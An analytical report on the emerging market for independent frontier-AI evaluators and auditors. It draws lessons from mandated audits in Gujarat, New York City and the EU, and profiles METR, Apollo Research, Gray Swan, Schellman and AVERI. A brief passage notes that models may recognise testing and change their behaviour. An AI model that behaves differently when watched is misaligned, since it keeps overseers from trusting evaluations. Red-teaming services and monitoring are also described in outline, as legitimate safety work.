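The mandates could bring METR and AVERI more work without more income. A developer that has to buy an audit will go to a firm that accepts payment, and the payment will help that firm grow. A levy would probably fit METR's policy, because METR already takes public money. A common fund would be harder to reconcile with that policy, because its money would still come from AI companies.

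## What happened when other laws made companies buy audits?

In other fields, compulsory audits have created work for auditors, but often less scrutiny than the rules seemed likely to bring. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely understated pollution until an experiment changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. In New York City, few employers posted the bias audits that the law requires for some hiring software, and the city did little to find out why. In the EU, auditors of the largest online platforms reported many breaches of specific rules, but mostly checked paperwork where the rules were vague.

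### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of the factories in the experiment were textile plants. A private auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

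Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900).
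- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants still under the usual system, so the researchers could compare reported with measured pollution in both groups. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where a plant passes without attracting attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

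| System | Auditors' reports | Colleges' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining that group.

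The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). This effect is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and among the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

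Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to be expensive for the plant. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading exceeded the limit by less than half.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers caution that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

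Plants in Gujarat under the usual system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors probably invented readings instead of taking them. This is a problem for California's SB 813, which limits fees to the market rate, because the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for an honest audit.

The EU Code and the Illinois Act have the same basic weakness as the usual system in Gujarat, since the company chooses its own evaluator or auditor. But pollution is much easier to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Checking whether a developer "substantially complied" with the Illinois Act would mean repeating much of the audit.

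Some model tests can be repeated. Under the middle estimate of 42 European evaluations a year, repeating 20% would mean about eight repeats, costing roughly $2 million in total if each cost as much as the original. However, paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team could strengthen their incentive to stick to a checklist.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor each year to test the tools for bias by race and sex. The employer must then post the results on its website. The auditor calculates how often a tool selects people from each group, or gives them above-median scores, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. Under a federal rule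 of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, but the city sets no pass mark.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that the law requires for applicants. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent other kinds of work. The true rate could be lower, because the researchers drew the sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found.

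The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and only one may need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that the law doesn't apply as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions.

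Employers make this judgment themselves, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, an uncertainty the researchers call "null compliance".

Some employers avoided the audit by not using the tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) describes others that stopped using them altogether.

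Other employers bought audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them, according to several auditors interviewed for a companion study. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and its lawyers may consider a city fine the smaller risk. Counting posted audits therefore understates how much work the law created for auditors, but the public got no benefit from the audits that stayed private.

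In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. After 16 months, they had 116 audits in 44 reports, by 11 known auditors. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Three auditors, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

The two studies give different figures for how often audits found possible bias, partly because one counted ratios and the other counted audits. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. An audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. The later study also had many more audits.

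Nearly all of the audits covered only the groups that the law names, and did not test for bias by age or disability, for example. The theory of checklist incentives predicts this. The required calculations are so standard that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's auditing company was able to build software to automate them, as they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

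A fixed calculation didn't make the audits reliable, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can use artificial test data when real data are insufficient, and Gerchick and colleagues found at least one case in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In 83% of audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that these applicants all belonged to a single group, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if they resemble the applicants whose race and sex are known.

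In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city's consumer and worker protection department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits.

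The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has promised to improve.

Frontier developers will find it harder to avoid an audit by interpreting the law narrowly. Illinois uses fixed thresholds that probably cover about seven companies, so journalists and competitors would notice a missing report. The EU Code leaves more room for null compliance, because signatories justify their exemptions to the AI Office, not the public. If a system card mentions no outside evaluator, readers can't tell whether the developer broke its commitment, used an exemption or just didn't mention the evaluator.

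### The EU's audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes these provisions as foundations for an industry of algorithm auditors. But three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024.

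Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations that auditors had to consider. Fees are harder to establish, since neither of the two detailed reviews discussed below, by Daniel Holznagel and by John Albert of the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, reports what any platform paid.

According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, auditors gave 18 of the 19 platforms a negative overall report, apparently because failing a single obligation could be enough. But *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that only one platform, X, received a negative opinion on either Article 34 or Article 35, which contain the Act's broadest duties. These articles require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights or public debate, and the field has no agreed benchmarks for doing so.

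For these duties, most auditors checked the platform's process. They looked at whether it had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its policies matched the law's formal requirements. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. In at least three audits, the auditor recommended clearer rules on when to do this assessment. Albert points out that auditors could instead have said whether a given launch should have triggered an assessment, but they would then have had to decide what "critical" meant.

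In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) traces much of the problem to the auditors' criteria. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each legal duty and, where available, added the company's own definitions of unclear words. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For instance, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours, so EY could check whether Facebook met that definition, but not whether 72 hours was fast enough.

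This approach can miss problems that are easy to see from outside. For example, platforms must offer a version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that the setting on Facebook and Instagram didn't stay on. Holznagel found no mention of this in EY's reports, which didn't specify how well the option had to work. He also found little sign of large-scale testing of the platforms. In audits he examined, EY, KPMG and Deloitte expressly declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, although the Act requires auditors to have the relevant technical skills.

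The reports had some unexpected value because they included definitions that the platforms had not previously made public. Regulators and critics can now dispute those definitions, including Facebook's 72 hours. Illinois audits could similarly reveal how developers interpret words such as "appropriate" in their frameworks, unless the developers redact that part.

### When auditors declined to give an opinion

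In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on whether four platforms had met their main systemic-risk duties: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Commission was already investigating all four. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised that auditors should often withhold a conclusion in such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

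The practice went beyond systemic risk. EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG did so on six for TikTok. Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 expressly allows this, and that an outside check matters most for duties that a platform may be breaking. The auditors had a point that the Commission could have had important evidence, but they could have reported what they found and warned that the Commission might know more.

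X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite an investigation and concluded that X had failed to assess and reduce some of its risks properly. X said it had separately assessed risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. X refused to adopt FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, in late 2025, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was investigating.

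Albert sees this as a possible sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The timing supports him, but this is one case, and companies change auditors for other reasons. Only one other platform of the 19, AliExpress, changed auditors. The other 17 may have kept theirs because the audits were good or because they caused little trouble.

KPMG (2026) reports that results improved in the second round, with the share of positive opinions rising from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones falling from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive "with comments". Platforms may well have fixed some problems, but the shares add up to 100% in each year, so they appear to leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If an auditor withholds an opinion that would have been negative, the figures improve even if the platform changes nothing. KPMG sells these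 audits, so it has an interest in saying the system works.

In the second round, auditors still found problems with how platforms met specific duties. KPMG lists terms and conditions, systems for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports among the continuing problems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audits of all 19 platforms and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified transparency practices.

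Of the three precedents, the EU's platform audits most closely resemble the Illinois audit. In both, the company chooses an auditor each year to check its compliance with a mixture of precise and vague duties, and publishes a version of the report. Illinois gives auditors less guidance than the EU, which has a separate regulation on how to perform platform audits. The Illinois audit also relies even more on the company's own standards, since developers write the frameworks that auditors check.

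The same problem could arise in Illinois if an auditor declined to say whether a client facing an investigation or lawsuit had substantially complied. If OpenAI's auditor gave no opinion on promises related to California's lawsuit over safety incidents because of that lawsuit, the audit would omit the subject that most concerned the public.

### Payer, scope and standards

The table compares the precedents with the two main sources of frontier AI demand.

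| Rule | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Who decides whether the duty applies | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The regulator, though some plants claimed to be exempt | Numerical limits |
| New York City | The employer | In practice, the employer | No pass mark |
| EU platform audits | The platform | The Commission designates platforms | Compliance with duties, some precise and some vague |
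| Illinois audit | The developer | Fixed thresholds | Substantial compliance with the law and the developer's framework |
| EU Code evaluations | The developer | Fixed threshold, with exemptions that the developer claims | The developer finds the risk acceptable, subject to the AI Office |

The only experimental evidence on who should pay comes from Gujarat, and it favours taking both payment and the choice of auditor away from the audited company. It doesn't show that a common fund would work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If nobody had checked the readings, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still accepted money from the plant for a favourable report. Proposals to pool fees or assign AI evaluators would copy only part of the tested reform unless they also included checks on the evaluators' work.

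The precedents support letting someone other than the company decide whether the audit duty applies. All 19 platforms that the Commission first designated had an audit. In New York, where employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, few posted an audit. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, and some disputed that they had to. The dirtiest plants may have been especially likely to stay out. If frontier developers behave the same way, those that expect an outside test to go badly will have the strongest reason to claim an EU exemption.

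The evidence is less clear on whether vaguer standards lead to more open-ended investigation. New York's rules defined a narrow calculation, and auditors did little beyond it. But without benchmarks for systemic risk, most EU auditors resorted to checking documents. FTI went further in its work for X under the same law, although X may also have had more problems to find.

If a law vaguely required AI companies to obtain a "rigorous" evaluation, evaluators probably wouldn't explore much. This strengthens the case for specifying the evaluator's time, access and freedom instead.

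Enforcement mattered in all three cases. Gujarat's regulator punished the worst polluters, and those plants cut their pollution. New York's department identified few violations, and an employer that posted nothing faced little risk of a penalty. In the EU, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but it based the decision on its own findings. Albert doubts that the audits added much on systemic risk.

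### When the measurements are still changing

None of these precedents settles how to audit frontier AI, because methods for testing models are still developing. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same equipment and procedures to measure the same pollutants, so when an auditor reported much less pollution than the college did, the researchers could reasonably suspect the auditor. If two teams disagree about whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, one may have been careless or dishonest, or one may have found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. Paying both teams to agree could discourage the better method.

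Even New York's calculation was hard to standardise, though it requires auditors to agree on much less than frontier evaluation does. The law defines each ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, generally because auditors differed on which groups to include in the comparison.

The EU's platform audits are the closest precedent for frontier AI model testing, because nobody had an established way to measure systemic risk when they began. But only two rounds have published results. Platforms are also in public use while auditors examine them, so researchers, journalists and campaigners can find some of what an auditor misses, as campaigners did with Facebook's feed setting. An outside evaluator may be the only person outside the company who can examine an unreleased AI model.

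The precedents also don't show whether compulsory audits help a young field improve its methods. New York's auditors had little reason to go beyond the required categories, because the law didn't require or reward better tests. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art methods, so its evaluators may behave differently if the AI Office enforces that requirement.

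## How do the rules change what evaluators sell and how they are organised?

So far the rules have changed how some evaluators describe their services more than how they earn their money. Since 2025 Apollo Research has become a for-profit company, METR has moved from testing single models towards assessing whole companies, and security auditors have begun to argue that they should have a role in frontier AI. But market demand, donors and alarming incidents explain most of these changes, and none of the organisations described below appears to have publicly reported any income from compliance work. The larger effects are still predictions, the most likely being that specialists will test the models and accredited firms will audit the companies.

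### METR

METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and relies on donors, so it has no customers in the usual sense.

METR's product has changed, though. It became known for testing single models, often around the time of release. In November 2025 it announced regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a near-term risk of loss of control, and asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work (METR, 2025). By June 2026 it considered periodic assessments of a company much more promising for judging risks from misalignment than checking one model at its public release.

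One recent assessment, which no law required, comes close to a compliance audit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined part of a safety report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Reaching these conclusions took technical judgment and a lot of private data. An Illinois auditor may have to answer similar questions about whether a company applied its own rules correctly.

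METR can afford such work because its donors have been generous. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months, for an organisation that recently had around 35 employees. Barnes once described METR as open to donations from employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding, but it now refuses any donation by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

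METR's only reported income clearly linked to the new rules comes from a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, by contrast, left the charity that had hosted it in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. It explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). An outside firm valued Apollo's intellectual property, the new company bought it from the nonprofit, and investors led by the venture firm 50Y provided the first capital.

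Apollo Research evaluates models for frontier developers, and a separate team at the company is building software to monitor AI agents as they write code. The company generally asks for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Under that policy, it would normally charge OpenAI for the four-month assessment they agreed in November 2026, but any fee remains undisclosed.

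Outside investors may want growth more than caution, which puts new pressure on evaluators. Apollo reserves two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission above other considerations. At the time of the change, only one of the board's three members was a mission director, so the other two could outvote that director.

Apollo became a company months before Illinois and California enacted their audit laws, and it had publicly discussed the change since 2023, so the timing does not support attributing the change to those laws. The EU Code already existed, so European demand may have contributed. Apollo itself attributed the demand to the growing abilities and risks of AI.

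Apollo Research wants outside scrutiny to become routine. It argues that third parties should carry out "training-run assessments", in which they follow a model through the later stages of training and examine saved versions, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to conduct these assessments itself, so it would benefit if a regulator adopted the idea.

### Gray Swan

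Gray Swan is a commercial tester that attacks models and their safeguards. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises automated attacks across hundreds of categories of harm, benchmarks for AI agents, hand-picked expert attackers, and data from public contests with more than 15,000 participants.

One evaluator describes its customers as frontier developers, companies deploying models in regulated fields, and safety teams. It offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and companies in regulated fields documentation "that satisfies regulators and auditors". Clients receive reproducible transcripts, an assessment of each failure's severity, and the raw data.

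This is the clearest case of an evaluator advertising its work as evidence for someone other than the client. Developers cited outside tests in system cards before any law mentioned them, so the case doesn't show that a rule created the product. The page gives no prices and doesn't separate clients with a legal duty from those that simply want a better product.

The format partly suits both kinds of testing. A company that promises reproducible evidence has a reason to sell the same benchmarks repeatedly. But the contests can reveal attacks nobody anticipated, and Gray Swan uses what it learns from them in its automated tests. An evaluator could meet the EU Code's demands for reproducible and up-to-date methods in much the same way.

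### Schellman

Schellman is a cybersecurity assessment firm that now sells accredited AI assurance, which means an outside body has checked the firm's competence and impartiality. Its income comes from client fees, and its most likely buyers are companies that want to show customers or regulators that their controls work. It has not needed a new legal form or donors to move into AI, because it is adding a service to an existing business.

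In *Schellman CEO*, the firm's chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), complains that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without saying who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on assessors' work.

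These rules would help firms like Desai's, which already follow similar ones in other fields. Desai also warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market, but she doesn't address whether a process too expensive for small evaluators would do the same.

### AVERI and Fathom

AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, wants to set the standards that auditors follow. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it isn't "trying to be the auditors exactly", though it plans some pilot audits. It produces research, draft standards and tools, such as a way for an auditor to attest to the quality of a company's private benchmarks without revealing their contents.

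AVERI has no obvious paying customer for this work, so it relies on donors. They include Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, and the AI Underwriting Company, which is involved in selling an AI certification and could gain from a larger audit market. Non-executive employees of frontier developers have also donated, and METR would now refuse such donations. Brundage says no single donor provides most of the funding.

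Brundage favours more demand for audits but fears that, if deadlines are unrealistic, auditors will produce "zillions of low-grade audits" to make a profit. He suggests legal protection for auditors who find things that companies don't want to hear, audit requirements in government purchasing, and a body to inspect AI auditors. His model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

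According to The Decoder, AVERI also sees demand outside the law, because corporate customers and insurers could insist on audits even if governments did not. In an April episode of the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses of the California and New York disclosure laws and the case for assessing organisations instead of individual models.

AVERI staff helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that AVERI co-founded. Brundage considers it a "bronze standard" and wants a stricter and more detailed one. These standards could influence what "best practices" comes to mean in Illinois if auditors and the state accept them.

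Fathom, another nonprofit concerned with independent AI verification, helps fund AVERI. Fathom takes money from philanthropists and refuses donations from all corporations, including AI developers, which is a stricter policy than AVERI's. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the evaluation field as growing but young.

### Designing tests or auditing them

A group that designs tests for a developer may have to give up auditing that developer, because California's AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work. Evaluators have about seven likely customers, so each such choice noticeably shrinks the market open to them.

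The tests are probably worth more than the audits. In the middle estimate, a European signatory needs seven outside evaluations a year, worth $1.75 million together, while an Illinois audit costs $0.6 million. A technically strong firm that could sell only one of the two to a given developer should usually choose the tests, unless a public institute would do them for free. Accounting and security firms would then do most of the audits. This prediction rests on assumed prices, but it matches what the two kinds of firm already do well.

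Strict separation would keep a test's developers out of the audit, so the auditor would have to learn about the test second-hand. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the line between developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation is blurry. An evaluator may need to know a great deal about how a test was built to interpret its result correctly. Some elicitation methods also have to change with each model, so the people who develop them need about as much access as those who run the test.

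Tests that work on any model reduce the problem. An evaluator can build and publish one without working for a particular developer, and an auditor at another organisation can check whether a developer used it properly.

The conflict of interest is greater when one firm sells both safeguards and tests of them. Gray Swan offers training that makes a model's safety behaviour harder to remove. If a developer bought that training and then hired Gray Swan to attack the result, Gray Swan would be judging its own product. Desai gives the similar example of a firm that issues a favourable report on controls it helped design. A developer may accept this conflict in a voluntary test it uses to fix bugs, but a regulator should be more reluctant to rely on a test with the same conflict.

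Other business with the developer raises the same concern. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group when Anthropic chose Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, to lead its first embedded evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The signatories would gain if a large competitor had to withdraw, but the same argument led financial regulators to limit what auditors may sell to their clients.

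### The cost of qualifying

California's registration fee should be small compared with the cost of the paperwork, record-keeping and security that the various rules require. An auditor that signs opinions on a company's safety will probably also want liability insurance, and insurers have little experience pricing it.

Security is the hardest of these costs for a small group to avoid, because an evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is an attractive target whatever its size. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its computing credits. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of the network that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

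In late 2025, Apollo Research was working towards certification under two international standards, one for information security and one for managing AI, and towards a SOC 2 report, an accountant's examination of a company's security controls. Established assurance firms sell this kind of report, so the rules may bring them evaluators as clients, as well as AI developers.

A simple calculation shows why size helps an audit firm. Suppose the firm needs one full-time specialist for security, registration and records, at AVERI's average cost of about $460,000 a year. The table shows what share of the firm's Illinois income this cost would take up at the middle audit price.

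| Illinois audits a year | Total fees | Share spent on the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6 million | 77% |
| 2 | $1.2 million | 38% |
| 4 | $2.4 million | 19% |
| 7 (the whole market) | $4.2 million | 11% |

A start-up with one client could hardly survive on these terms. A firm like Schellman can spread the cost across clients in other industries, and METR can pay it from donations.

Working on the developer's premises would lower the cost. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware and office space. Brundage raises the option of issuing company laptops to auditors so that they benefit from the developer's spending on security. But the auditor then depends more on the company it is auditing, and has to trust that nobody there is reading its notes.

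### Accredited auditors or specialist researchers?

The case for accredited auditors draws on practices that other professions have developed over decades. Desai argues that an opinion is only as credible as the people who give it and the evidence they gathered. An accredited assessor works to defined criteria, records its conflicts of interest, and expects someone else to check the quality of its work. If a developer objects to a finding, the assessor can cite those rules in its defence.

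Specialist researchers reply that careful procedure is of little use to someone who can't tell whether a test worked. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that "black-box" tests, which rely on prompts and answers, give only a preliminary view of a model's safety. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may change their behaviour, so an evaluator also needs to examine a model's internal workings. In September, Apollo Research added that tests of a model's final version could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, whose causes arose much earlier in development.

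Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that a small research team can do the job either. Commenting on METR's access to Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Krell answered that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. By contrast, John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

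Nearly everyone in this dispute sells the kind of expertise they consider essential, so past work is a better guide than the arguments. The EU's platform audits support the specialists on technical questions, because several large accounting firms declined to give an opinion on the platforms' algorithms even though they had the professional rules that Desai describes. METR's review of Anthropic's threshold also supports the specialists, since reading documents alone would probably not have shown that the threshold was in doubt.

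The specialists have few rules to protect them when a developer objects. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced its *Frontier Risk Report*. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Most editors would cut weak, irrelevant claims, but the high bar for contesting redactions is more troubling. An independent quality reviewer could check decisions of that sort.

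Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither is enough to assess every aspect of an AI system. She points to a new joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Illinois allows this approach, because an audit firm can qualify by working with technical experts. It is not yet clear who will lead such work. If the accounting firm holds the contract and decides the scope, it can keep the specialists from examining anything outside the audit plan.

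### Ties to effective altruism

Politics may affect the choice of evaluators as much as qualifications do. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to both effective altruism and the companies they assess. Many supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, consider advanced AI a grave risk. Curi also reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too closely tied to the leading developers.

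The critics point out that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

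The criticism about the movement is the weaker of the two. An evaluator who worries about AI may look harder for problems, and readers can check the evidence if the report includes enough of it. A shared outlook could still lead a small group to ask the same questions and miss the same problems, which is a good reason to use several evaluators.

Ties to developers deserve more attention. The spokesperson's reply addresses the investigation that has ended but not future assessments of OpenAI, which the same investigator should probably not take part in. Apollo already handles a similar problem by barring anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it.

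Replacing these groups with large contractors would not remove the conflicts. Curi names Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, among the many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, criticised existing evaluations for concentrating on performance and neglecting problems such as how often models write software with security holes. His technical point is fair, but a large contractor is likely to have other business with developers or their biggest customers, as Accenture does. Those ties involve far more money than a researcher's friendships do.

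### Could audit fees pay for research?

An annual audit gives an evaluator predictable income, while open-ended work depends on donors and on a developer's willingness to grant access. METR's latest investigation of Anthropic depended on donors and on an invitation that Anthropic could have withheld. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

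Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

Anthropic also decides how much access each evaluator gets and how freely it can publish. CNA describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. METR, in the highest, has access close to an employee's and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can still require limited redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier with a review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will consider promoting it afterwards, and that prospect gives an evaluator a strong reason to be easy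 to work with.

Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. If that pattern spread, commercial firms would get the fees while donors paid for much of the independent work.

Evaluators' profits from audits would be too small to pay for much independent research. In the middle estimate, all the work under the EU Code and the Illinois Act is worth $14.7 million a year, including what developers would have bought anyway. If evaluators made a 15% profit on all of it and spent that profit on research, they could employ about five people in total. Donors' recent commitments to METR are nearly five times the value of a year's worth of this work. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a single grant to Epoch AI of $22.7 million in October 2026, which is also more than a year's worth.

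More money might not produce many more researchers. According to Business Standard, Barnes said that METR struggled to hire enough people even after raising substantial funds, because talent was scarce. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, whereas the estimates of what the mandates would cost are based on $460,000 per person, including overheads. A mandate that needed people of this calibre would cost more than the middle estimate and could draw some of them away from research.

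Apollo Research comes closest to testing whether commercial work can support research inside one organisation. It plans to expand its research while a separate team turns the results into products, but it still expects philanthropy to pay for part of the research. Gray Swan also builds its commercial tests on its own research. At both companies, research has documented benefits for products, but neither has shown that compliance fees pay for research that no client ordered.

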